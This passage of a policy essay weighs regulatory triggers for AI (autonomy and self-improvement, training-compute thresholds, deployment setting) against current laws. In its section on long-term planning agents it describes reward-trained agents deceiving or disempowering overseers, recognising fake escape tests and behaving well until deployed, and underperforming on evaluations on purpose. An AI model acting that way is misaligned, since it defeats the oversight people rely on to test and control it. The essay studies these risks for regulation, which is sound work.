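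The table sorts the four versions by what they do. A trigger based on ability would apply to all four, because they share a model. That is right for some duties. For example, the company should guard the model equally well in all four cases, because a thief could run it with any scaffold. But a duty to review unattended repairs only makes sense for C and D.

### The Future of Life Institute's tiers

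Some recent proposals keep autonomy but replace self-improvement with other properties. The most detailed of them is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, suggests reading AGI as "autonomous general intelligence" and counts how many of the three properties a system has to a high degree:

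- **Autonomy** is strong if the system can do many-step tasks or take complex actions in the real world without significant human oversight. Driverless cars and financial trading bots qualify, while GPT-4 does not.
- **Generality** is strong if the system has a wide scope, can do tasks that nobody specifically trained it for, and is good at learning new ones. GPT-4 qualifies, as does the game-playing program MuZero. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, does not.
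- **Intelligence** is strong if the system matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold, MuZero and OpenAI's o3 qualify, and GPT-4 does not.

The duties increase with the count, except in the top tier, which depends on computing power.

| Tier | Systems covered | Duty before training | Duty before deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
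| 0 | Strong in none | None | None |
| 1 | Strong in one | None | Safety audits by national authorities, who attack the system both with and without access to its internals |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with the national authority | Authorities' approval of an assessment showing that the risk of major harm is below a set level |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Authority's approval of a safety and security plan | Authorities' certification of a formal proof that the system meets its specifications, including controllability and a kill switch that can't be removed |
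| 4 | Over 10^27 operations in training, or 10^20 per second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The tier 4 ban would last until an international agreement lifted the cap on computing power. For tier 2, the Future of Life Institute has in mind something like the American rule for nuclear power plants, whose operators must show that the annual risk of a meltdown is below one in a million.

Counting the three properties treats them as interchangeable, which gives odd results. MuZero, a program that plays board games and video games, is strong in generality and intelligence, so it shares tier 2 with o3 and would need an approved estimate of its risk of causing major harm. A driverless car moves up from tier 1 to tier 2 once it drives as well as an expert human, even though a car is mostly dangerous when it drives badly.

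The scheme also doesn't separate C from D. If the model all four share is general and matches human experts, A and B are in tier 2, because a person still makes or approves each repair, while C and D are both in tier 3. The institute mentions self-improvement only as something a system with all three properties might go on to do. An advantage of treating C and D alike is that the strict duties begin before any self-improvement does. A disadvantage is that C would need a formal proof of safety, so the scheme would take similar products, which are already on sale, off the market until someone supplied one.

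Producing such a proof might take a long time. Goertzel and Pitt list three obstacles to proving that an AGI is friendly: the proof would probably require big advances in mathematics, it would need a formal definition of friendliness, and it might need a formal description of the physical world. The Future of Life Institute asks for proof of controllability, which is narrower than friendliness, and expects that AI may soon be able to write verifiable code that does the work of today's opaque neural networks. AI could well help with the mathematics, but a proof that a system "will never resist being turned off" still needs a precise definition of resistance, perhaps one that includes talking the operator out of it. Without that definition, tier 3 is a ban in practice. The institute would probably accept a ban, because it thinks controllable tools can deliver almost all the benefits that people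 expect from AGI.

A system's tier can also rise after its model is trained, when it is too late for an authority to approve the training plan. For example, a developer could train a model for version A and register it as tier 2, and a customer could then add a scaffold that moves the system to tier 3. The authority could avoid this by assuming the most autonomous scaffold from the start, but then A would be in tier 3 as well.

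Anthony Aguirre, one of the institute's founders, argues at greater length for the same three-part test in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Aguirre would add strict liability for systems that are strong in all three properties, so that victims wouldn't have to prove the developer had been careless. This would at least hold someone responsible when nobody can check each action. Liability is a weaker protection against a catastrophe, because afterwards there might be no court to hear the case and no company able to pay.

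### Autonomy as the whole trigger

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face rank systems by how much control people have handed to the model, not by whether it can improve itself. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successive levels above that, the model chooses between branches of the program, decides which tools to use, and decides whether to take another step. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code without limits that people set in advance. Mitchell and her colleagues argue that the risks to people grow with each transfer of control, and that nobody should build systems at the highest level.

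Version C is at or near the top of this ranking, so Mitchell and colleagues would be much stricter about it than a supporter of the paired trigger. Their argument has the advantage of not depending on any view about hard takeoffs, since an unattended agent can leak private data or delete files without getting more intelligent. But if risk grows with each level of autonomy, that alone doesn't show where to stop. The benefits may grow too, and an agent that can write any code inside a sandbox may be less dangerous than a less autonomous one with access to a bank's payment system.

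### People can do harm with systems that aren't autonomous

A criminal could ask version A to find faults in a hospital's software and then exploit them by hand. The person approving every step would be the attacker. Karnofsky gives a similar example, in which a model coaches a novice through building a biological weapon and the harm could be enormous.

In the email that Atkins reposted, Goertzel worried more about "evil humans using AI in evil ways" than about autonomous AI. At the time, Goertzel had no big concerns about AI turning evil for reasons of its own, because it would grow up serving people, not competing with predators. Goertzel and Pitt also mention the argument that moderately advanced AGI in the wrong hands may be a greater risk than highly advanced AGI going wrong by itself.

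A supporter of the paired trigger can reply that a law can have other triggers too. A developer might have to guard against weapons advice once a model can give it, and meet further duties once a system can improve itself unsupervised. I think this reply succeeds, but anyone who makes it must give up the claim that systems without autonomy can safely go unregulated. The opening premise was also too generous. A person who operates a system is a safeguard only if that person wants to prevent the harm, and blaming a criminal afterwards does not undo the harm to the hospital's patients.

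### Improvement may come from a whole research process

The paired trigger applies to a single system that acts autonomously and improves itself. Drexler argues that rapid progress doesn't require such a system. AI research consists of loosely connected tasks, such as developing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better architectures and designing chips, and none of them requires competence at everything. As AI takes over more of these tasks, progress can speed up without any agent transforming itself. Self-transforming agents could result from this research and might be dangerous, but they have no natural role in carrying it out.

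There are also usually better ways to improve a system than self-modification. A developer can collect data from many copies, use it centrally to build an upgrade, test the upgrade, and send it to all of them. Putting the whole research operation inside one agent would make that agent harder to build, and Drexler sees no offsetting gain in performance.

Suppose the company split version D into five services, one each to propose experiments, write the training code, run the training, score the results and prepare the best model for release. Each service waits for a request, does its job and stops. An evaluator who tested them one at a time would find no autonomous, self-improving system. But if the company connects them so that each one's output becomes the next one's request, together they do what D did, and the new model can power better versions of all five.

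The natural reply is to apply the trigger to the whole operation, by asking whether the company can go from an idea to an improved model in use without a person making any important decisions. This fits the broad meaning of self-improvement and covers work that never leaves the company, but it makes the trigger harder to check. An evaluator can test a model in a laboratory, but would have to go inside the company to find out who decides what. The answer may also change a little every month as people hand over more tasks to AI.

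Drexler might not think the connected services need strict duties. He expects AI development to reach a pace with "no obvious limits" and still be readily controllable, since people can guide and monitor basic research from outside its central loop without slowing it. Closer scrutiny could come when someone turns the research into products that act in the world. This is plausible for research that stays in a sandbox, but outside monitoring works only if people understand what they see. Someone who reads a summary of ten thousand experiments is in much the same position as the reviewer who spends ten seconds on each repair. Drexler also warns that advanced AI services could help someone build a dangerous agent, and that extreme risks, though relatively avoidable, might arrive sooner than expected.

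Drexler's account was partly right. Developers train their models centrally and release them as fixed versions. But a coding agent such as Claude Code is a general-purpose model in a scaffold, and one such model could plausibly do several of the five jobs. A trigger applied only to individual systems would therefore cover some of what matters, but a company could escape it by rearranging its software.

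### Autonomy is what makes agents useful

Customers would buy version C because it saves them the 33 hours a day that careful review of B's repairs would take. A rule that required human review before every repair would remove most of C's value. If C also fixes faults before criminals find them, the rule would make its customers less safe.

This objection is stronger against Mitchell and colleagues, and against tier 3 of the institute's scheme, than against the paired trigger. The paired trigger leaves C with ordinary duties and reserves the strict ones for D, where the burden falls on AI developers and anyone who would have benefited from faster progress. Even for C, supervision doesn't have to mean approving every repair. A reviewer who picked 20 of the day's 400 repairs at random and spent five minutes on each would need 100 minutes. That wouldn't prevent a one-off disastrous repair, but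 it would probably reveal a common fault within a few days.

The Future of Life Institute answers that the benefits don't depend on AGI. It says, for example, that AI tools could save millions of lives a year on the roads. Presumably many of those tools would be driverless cars, which the institute also uses as an example of strong autonomy. So it accepts that autonomy is useful and objects only to combining it with generality and expert-level intelligence. That argument works for cars, but it is less convincing for an agent sold on its ability to do almost any office job unattended, because customers are paying for that combination.

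A rule that exempts useful systems must distinguish them from dangerous ones. Goertzel and Pitt believe that narrow AI and AGI differ in kind, but doubt that anyone could devise a rigorous test for the difference. They ask at what level of intelligence a government would ban a call-centre chatbot or a house-cleaning robot, and report that a workshop of about a dozen AGI experts, held largely to devise such tests, reached no definite conclusion. They also expect that if one country slowed its research, others would speed up theirs to gain an economic advantage. They are arguing against a ban on AGI research, and a duty to retest a system after it changes would be much easier to accept. That duty would still need a threshold, and the Future of Life Institute sets the threshold for its top tier by counting arithmetic operations.

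## The view that the way a system is built should decide

The number of operations in a training run, the structure of a system's code and the method of its training are all facts about how the system is built. The reasons for using such facts as triggers are mostly practical. A developer knows them before the system runs, so a duty can begin before a dangerous system exists. They stay the same however the system behaves under test, which matters if a capable system might recognise a test and hide what it can do. They are also easy to find out. Skilled evaluators might take weeks to learn whether version D could run its own research programme, whereas the company probably has a record of the computing power used to train D's model.

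The drawback of this view is that facts about how a system is built matter only as signs of what it can do or is likely to do, and some are much better signs than others.

### Code that can change itself

When programmers wrote AI by hand, it made sense to look at the code. An inspector who read Eurisko's heuristics could have told it apart from a chess program whose rules never changed.

Even then, self-modification was a weak sign of danger. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) points out that self-modifying programs are common. Some computer viruses rewrite themselves to avoid detection, and other software does it to resist reverse engineering, but neither changes its underlying algorithm. Programs that do improve themselves often stop improving quickly. Yampolskiy's example is a program that makes other programs run faster.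 If someone applies it to its own source code, it might gain 20% in speed the first time, 3% the second, and nothing after a few more rounds.

In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working program that kept getting better at improving itself, and he considered it an open question whether any system could deliberately invent a more capable one. So an inspector could see that a program was able to rewrite itself without knowing whether doing so would make it more capable.

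The code reveals even less about what a trained network can do. The program that runs a language model mostly describes how to multiply large tables of numbers, called weights, and the model's abilities lie in the weights. Almost the same program can run a model that barely writes a sentence and one that repairs software unaided. An inspector can examine the weights too, but nobody can yet derive a list of abilities from them. Since the weights normally stay fixed during use, a highly capable model would look to the inspector like a program that can't change itself.

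The scaffold is ordinary code that a programmer can change in an afternoon. Version B could edit its own scaffold as soon as someone gave it write access to the right folder. If strict duties applied to any system that can modify its own code, the company could avoid them by making that folder read-only, which a customer could undo in a minute. The duties wouldn't apply to Version D even without that change, because it trains a successor and leaves its own code alone. Yampolskiy noticed that a system that replaces most of its code is building a different system, so it is unclear what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to.

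Checking which files an agent can change is still worthwhile, but this is a check on its permissions and has little to do with how it was built.

### Agents trained to plan far ahead

Training methods might be a better sign, because they affect what a system aims at. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for good results, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a policy article in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) are concerned with agents trained this way that plan over long periods far better than people do. They propose a rule for a slightly wider class, "long-term planning agents", which are algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a given goal better over a long period.

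They worry about the incentives of an agent trained to maximise its reward over, say, a year. If its programmers can withhold the reward or switch the agent off, an agent that plans well enough has a reason to protect its reward by deceiving them or removing their control if it gets the chance. In a 2024 interview on the Center for AI Policy podcast, Cohen argues that a very advanced reinforcement learning agent will probably be good at maximising reward, and that fully maximising reward means eliminating anything that might interrupt it.

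Cohen's more careful version has several assumptions:

- The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about the world.
- It gathers information whenever the information is worth the cost.
- It can't rule out in advance that tampering with the way its reward arrives would count as success.
- It can experiment with such tampering fairly cheaply.
- Some course of action open to it would actually succeed in taking control.

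The assumption about tampering is the most doubtful. The training process uses reward to adjust the network, but that doesn't mean the finished network makes plans to get reward. Many people would refuse to enter a machine that gave them whatever experiences they liked, as Cohen acknowledges, and nobody understands the brain well enough to explain why. Cohen answers that an agent will do better in a complicated world if it is open-minded about what leads to reward, so the most capable agents are the most likely to consider tampering. This prediction is plausible, but nobody had built such agents when Cohen made it.

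Cohen thinks testing such agents would fail to resolve this uncertainty in the cases that matter most. If evaluators give a capable agent a real opportunity to escape, it may escape. If the opportunity is fake, an agent that recognises this has good reason to behave well until someone deploys it. A fake opportunity could fool every agent for years, with hundreds of papers confirming that it works, and then fail on the first agent able to recognise it.

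A passed test is therefore weak evidence about a very capable agent, although a failed test would still be strong evidence. Karnofsky's buffer doesn't fully solve this. It allows for evaluators who slightly underestimate a model, but nobody knows how large the buffer needs to be if the model is underperforming on purpose.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. According to a database abstract of the article, they would also make reporting mandatory. Under their rule, an agent is "dangerously capable" if its developers trained it with enough resources that it could have the dangerous abilities, so nobody has to test the finished agent. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous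 Operations*, quotes this definition and notes that Cohen and colleagues don't say how much is enough. The only specific measure they suggest is training compute.

In the interview, Cohen proposes that regulators list the abilities an agent would need to escape human control, then estimate what resources and training would produce them. Cohen says the safe limit might be 10 to the power of twenty-something operations, or perhaps thirty-something. That range is too wide to write into law, and narrowing it would require the kind of forecast that a trigger based on how a system is built was supposed to avoid.

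It is also hard to say which of today's systems belong to the class. Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate people, because getting better at imitation only makes a system more like a person. In 2024 Cohen called chatbots an "unholy hybrid" because they are technically reinforcement learners but get most of their ability from imitating human text. Developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning, especially for models that reason at length before they answer, so a trigger that covered every system trained with reinforcement learning would cover nearly all the leading models.

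The length of the planning period would then have to distinguish the dangerous agents from the rest. A regulator could check the training records to see how long each episode lasted before the developer added up the reward and started again. Cohen has designed an agent that would do well on this check. It works in a sealed room and maximizes only the reward from the current episode, which ends before anyone opens the door.

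But training a model on short tasks doesn't limit it to short plans. A model trained on two-hour tasks could pursue one goal for months if a scaffold stored its notes and kept restarting it. A scaffold could also ask a pure imitator for 1,000 plans and use a separate program to pick the one with the best expected long-term results. Cohen and colleagues' definition arguably covers that arrangement, since the combined system is an algorithm that prefers some plans to others. If so, the definition is no longer about training, and an authority has to see the scaffold before applying it.

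Cohen accepts that the rule would stop some agents that would have been safe, or even "magnificent". Cohen isn't optimistic about drawing a tight boundary and doesn't think society can safely wait for one, but would relax the ban once researchers know how to make such agents safe. In the abstract of a talk, Cohen adds that the known remedies, including imitation and shorter planning periods, seem to make systems less capable, so countries would have to coordinate to avoid a race to the bottom. A ban is one of the most burdensome requirements a trigger can impose. The argument from incentives may justify close scrutiny of these agents, but a ban requires more confidence that the argument applies to the systems people actually build.

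### Counting the operations in training

Training compute is a much simpler thing to regulate. For a standard language model, the estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × *parameters* × *training tokens*

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, including the weights, and tokens are the word fragments that make up the training text. Processing each token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

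Suppose the model in the software-repair system has 70 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The estimate is

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

which is below the EU's line of 10^25. It would have taken about 24 trillion tokens to cross it. The result is the same whether the model only chats, as in version A, or runs unattended, as in C and D.

The formula also works for larger and smaller models. Osogami applies it to Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and the same number of training tokens as the previous example, and gets about 4 × 10^25. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports an official example with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22.

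An outsider can make a similar estimate from the hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, a run of 10^25 operations would occupy about 1,000 chips for a year, and longer in practice because chips rarely reach their rated speed. A company can't carry out a run this large by accident, and a cloud provider could notice it without seeing the company's code or data.

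### The lines in current law

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain the thresholds in the EU's AI Act. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains the text of California's SB 53. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gave New York's RAISE Act its present form, and Illinois's SB 315 is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

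| Law | Training compute | Revenue test | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Above 10^23 FLOP, a model that generates language, or images or video from text, normally counts as general-purpose | None | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data |
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25, the law presumes systemic risk | None | Also model evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |
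| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Fuller duties above $500 million a year | Transparency reports, and incident reports within 15 days; larger companies also publish a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments |
| New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26 | Fuller duties above $500 million a year | Similar to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Above 10^26 | Fuller duties above $500 million a year | Similar to New York's, plus annual independent audits of larger companies |

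The EU and California thresholds already apply. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Illinois's framework and audit duties begin a year later.

Because compute is known early, these laws can apply before training ends. The state definitions cover a developer who has started a training run and intends to exceed 10^26 operations. In the EU, a company may have to notify the Commission before training ends, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. The states' definitions of catastrophic risk mention serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, but this doesn't affect which models the laws cover.

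Better evidence can override the European thresholds. In the European Commission's example, a model trained with 10^24 operations purely to transcribe speech exceeds the lower threshold but isn't general-purpose, because it can do only one kind of task. A model below that threshold can still count as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. At the upper threshold, a company can contest the presumption that its model poses systemic risk, and the Commission can designate models as posing systemic risk when the presumption doesn't cover them. Officials can therefore settle most cases with an arithmetic estimate and save the harder questions for the exceptions.

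The revenue test depends on the company's income rather than on how the model works. New York originally used a spending test instead, which covered companies that had spent over $5 million on a single model and over $100 million in total, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Revenue is easy to check, and the revenue test spares small companies most of the paperwork. But a start-up with wealthy investors and no customers could train one of the world's most capable models without ever having to publish a safety framework, though it would still have to file transparency and incident reports.

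The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests focusing regulation more on the large companies that develop the most powerful AI and less on individual models, because criteria based on a model's characteristics can quickly go out of date. American regulators treat financial and insurance firms in much the same way. This approach might work well for the company that split version D into five connected services, since a regulator of the whole company could ask how the services fit together even if no single model exceeded the threshold. The regulator would still need another way to decide which of the company's systems require stronger safeguards.

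### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds mainly as a way to decide which models to examine more closely. Larger training runs have tended to produce models that make better predictions, and those models have tended to be more capable. More capable models can do more harm when misused, and more people rely on them. A developer can stay under the threshold by training with less compute, but will usually end up with a weaker model that poses less risk. Because large training runs are expensive, the threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to comply.

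They call compute a "crude proxy" for capabilities and an even cruder one for risk, so they don't think it should generally determine which safeguards a model needs. In their view, exceeding a compute threshold should lead to notification and evaluation, and the evaluation results, for instance against capability thresholds, should help decide which safeguards to require. A regulator might require precautions at first, but a developer should be able to drop them if they prove unnecessary.

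This removes much of the conflict with the autonomy trigger. A regulator could use compute to choose which models to test, then reserve the strict duties for systems that can act unsupervised and improve themselves. The number of models to test looks manageable for now. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful exceed 10^26 operations, with about 30 projected by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. It is feasible to test 30 models thoroughly for autonomy, though not every program on the market.

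California seems to want a measure of this kind even if the number changes. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and consider whether developers can tell in advance that a definition covers them, how simple it is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the result. An ability test would do badly on all three criteria.

False alarms from a filter do little harm, since each one leads only to an unnecessary evaluation. A miss is worse, because nobody looks at the model. This is a reason to set the threshold low, and the EU's is a tenth of the American ones. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with about 4 × 10^25 operations, is above the EU threshold and below the other three.

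### Better algorithms and computing after training

A compute threshold that is low enough today may not stay that way. Suppose, as an invented example, that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third every year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations now would take 3.7 × 10^24 after three years, and a developer could reach it without crossing even the EU's upper threshold.

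Some thresholds may need to rise. Heim and Koessler report that training compute has been growing about fourfold a year, so more and more ordinary models cross any fixed threshold. If those models turn out to be fairly harmless, the threshold should go up. A single threshold could easily be too high for the most efficient developers and too low for everyone else. California's legislature anticipated part of this problem when it found that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

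Developers also improve models after the main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and similar techniques can be worth as much as 5 to 20 times the original compute. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that would be equivalent to between 3.2 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^26 operations. The top of that range is above the American thresholds, even though the model's main run was below the European one.

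They nevertheless recommended counting only the main run, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total, and at most about 14% in nearly every case they knew of. This was reasonable in 2024, but it has become less so as developers have put more of their computing into reinforcement learning. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues more broadly that nearly every major rule assumes that the scale of the main run drives capability, and that later developments have undermined this assumption. The three state laws do count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. That helps when the later training uses a lot of compute, but the official total barely changes if a developer gets a fivefold gain from 1% more compute.

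The total excludes computing done while a model is in use. Osogami argues that much of an agent's reasoning ability comes from this stage, for example from searching through many possible sequences of steps. The 70-billion-parameter model needs about 1.4 × 10^11 operations to produce a token, so an agent that writes a million tokens while working on a repair uses about 1.4 × 10^17, or one part in 45 million of the training total. If the agent made 1,000 attempts and kept one that passed every check, it might succeed far more often, and the extra computing would still be negligible beside the training run.

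Adding this computing to the training total would therefore achieve very little, and a separate limit has its own problems. Osogami points out that researchers know less about how ability grows with computing in use, and that several people might run the same agent in parallel without knowing about one another. An agent can also store results and reuse them later, so it is unclear when one run ends and the next begins. The Future of Life Institute's cap of 10^20 operations per second avoids the last problem by limiting speed. But it would let the 70-billion-parameter model produce about 700 million tokens a second, enough for a very large number of unattended agents.

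Osogami proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement, regardless of how developers built it. If experience shows that sequences of, say, 99 actions carry very low risk, the agent may take 100, and a longer record would justify a higher limit. The 70-billion-parameter model could then face no limit in version A, where it takes no actions, and a strict one in version C.

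## The view that the setting and the permissions should decide

Osogami's limit on unsupervised actions depends on what people let a system do, however capable it is. On a broader version of this view, safety duties should depend on where people use a system and what they let it do there.

Suppose version C makes one harmful repair in every 10,000. At 400 repairs a day, that is about one every 25 days. On a hobbyist's website, a bad repair might break a photo gallery for an afternoon. In a hospital's prescription software, it might give a patient the wrong dose. The model, its error rate and its training compute are the same in both places, so a trigger based only on those facts would either burden the hobbyist or leave the patients with too little protection.

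Permissions also come from someone who can be held responsible for them. Somebody at the hospital gave C access to the prescription software, and an investigator can ask why. The hospital can also withdraw that access quickly. Nobody chooses a model's abilities in the same way, because developers often find out what it can do only after training it.

The idea has a fair amount of support. Schuett and colleagues ran a public consultation alongside their expert survey, and 14 of its 45 participants suggested thresholds based on the setting or the number of users. Capability thresholds came up 19 times and autonomy 11 times.

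### Five roles for the user

The most careful account of graded permission is *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which Feng, McDonald and Zhang wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to work without its user's involvement. They distinguish five levels by the user's role and illustrate them with one agent, which has the same model, tools and computer at every level. The user asks it to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out.

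| Level | User's role | How the work gets done |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, while the agent suggests search terms, summarises reports and completes code |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent divide the tasks, and the user can edit the agent's work or take it over |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice; the user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over |
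| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants a consequential action approved |
| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the whole report; the user can read its logs or switch it off |

A highly capable agent can therefore work at a low level of autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user. A weak agent can work at a high level if its job is simple, such as doing routine calculations in the background. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares this scale with an older one by Morris and colleagues, which instead links higher autonomy to growing capability. The two accounts are compatible because capability limits how much autonomy is useful for a given job, and the developer can choose any level up to that limit.

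Mitchell and colleagues would ban fully autonomous agents, but Feng and colleagues see some uses for level 5. It might be justified in a closed environment, or where the material is so complex that a person's interventions would make the result worse.

The levels don't measure reach, which Feng and colleagues treat as part of a separate property, agency. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that whether an action can be undone has nothing to do with who authorised it. If version B deletes a database that has no backup, the data is lost even if a person approved the deletion. A rule based on permissions should therefore consider what an agent can irreversibly change, as well as how closely people supervise it.

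Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates to make the levels enforceable. A government agency, a nonprofit or a company would certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent with evidence that it stays within that level, and the certifier would run its own tests. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate. If a customer added a scaffold that turned version A into version C, A's certificate would no longer apply, but enforcing this would depend on someone noticing the change.

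They suggest testing an agent with no human help at first, then adding help until it reaches a set success rate. The least help it needs determines its level. This method might give the same level to an agent that stops at a difficult step because it can't go on and one that stops because its developer told it to ask. But the second agent could work unsupervised as soon as someone changed a setting.

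### Keeping power away from capable systems

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a broader argument for regulating use. They divide the feared loss of control into two steps. First, AI systems become capable enough to gain a lot of power, meaning the ability to change their surroundings. Then people lose control of them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to keep growing indefinitely, but think people can prevent the first step by limiting what capable systems can do.

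They also argue that a model often can't tell whether a request is harmful. A persuasive email might be marketing or phishing, which tricks people into giving away their passwords. The attacker's purpose may appear only in the software that connects the model to a list of victims. A model that refused to write persuasive emails would frustrate honest users, so the better defences are email filters, browser warnings and staff training.

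Narayanan and Kapoor don't want people to approve every action. They expect reviewers to become rubber stamps, or a less safe competitor to win the customers. They prefer methods from security and safety engineering:

- Least privilege gives a system only the access its task requires.
- Circuit breakers stop it when it crosses a preset limit. (Yudkowsky's improvements counter is an early example.)
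- Monitoring alerts a person when something unusual happens.
- Reversible actions let people undo mistakes.

Version C could work this way by repairing a copy of the customer's software. The live version would switch to the repaired copy gradually, and switch back if errors increased. That would keep most of the time saved by not reviewing 400 repairs a day.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. Their example is a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it stole them, its owners would shut it down long before anyone let it run something important. This argument is convincing for systems that are clumsy or too literal, but less so for the agents that worry Cohen, which behave well because they recognise a test. People would give such an agent more power because of its good record on minor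 tasks.

Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can detect it by examining a system's internals and using other AI systems. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that control is sufficient without alignment (making a system's goals match what people intend). The disagreement is mostly about systems much more capable than people. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will be meaningfully more capable than people working with AI. If they are wrong, their case for relying on control is much weaker.

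### Who drives the car

SAE J3016, the standard scale for automation in road vehicles, runs from level 0 to level 5. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites it as an example of how a graded scale can anchor regulation, and traces the approach to a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely.

| Level | What the car does | Who must deal with a problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
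| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help | The driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | The driver, who watches the road throughout |
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | The driver, who watches the road throughout |
| 3 | Drives itself in certain conditions | The person in the driving seat, when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives itself in certain conditions | The car, which must reach a safe state unaided |
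| 5 | Drives itself wherever a person could | The car |

The scale sets out how the work of driving is divided between the person and the system. Liability for a crash depends on each country's law, but it is related to that division. At level 2 it is natural to hold the driver responsible, but a level 4 taxi may have nobody in the driving seat, so the obvious choice is the company that built or runs it.

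Levels 3 and 4 also depend on the setting. A taxi that can drive itself around a sunny city may be unable to do so on an icy mountain road. Version C's permission could be limited in a similar way. For instance, version C could be allowed to repair a shop's product pages unattended, but not its payment system.

Narayanan and Kapoor use driverless cars to show that regulators can make such permissions matter. Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively than its competitor Waymo and had worse safety results. They think losing its licence was a big part of why Cruise fell behind. They compare only four companies, so the evidence that safer firms do better commercially is weak. But the case does show that an authority can withdraw a permission without measuring how intelligent the system is.

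It helps that people notice car crashes and can usually trace them to a particular vehicle. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where researchers still dispute which harms the recommendation algorithms cause. Software agents could cause either kind of harm. A deleted database is easy to trace, but a small security fault that C introduces today might go unnoticed until a criminal uses it next year.

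### High-risk uses in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses, separately from its compute threshold for general-purpose models. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. The Act also covers some AI in products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices. So the same model might be part of a high-risk system when it ranks job applicants but not when it suggests recipes.

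These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its stated reasons are delays in producing technical standards and guidance and in setting up national authorities. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date will come under the duties only if their design later changes significantly. A trigger that doesn't rely on ability tests can evidently still be slow to introduce, because companies need to know what the duties require.

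Under the Act, a company that turns someone else's general-purpose system into a high-risk one takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then supply documentation, explain known failures and give technical access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer can therefore leave the duties to a customer who probably knows much less about how the model fails.

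The list doesn't depend on how much autonomy a system has. If version B and version C did the same high-risk job, both would be listed, although the duty to provide human oversight would be much harder to meet with C. The Omnibus does mention "Agentic AI", but in a set of codes that describe which technologies an assessment body is competent to inspect. The code helps determine who may inspect an agent, not whether the agent needs inspecting.

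### Machines that change their own behaviour

The European Union's machinery regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), combines a setting with a form of self-improvement. It applies from 20 January 2027, though some provisions took effect earlier.

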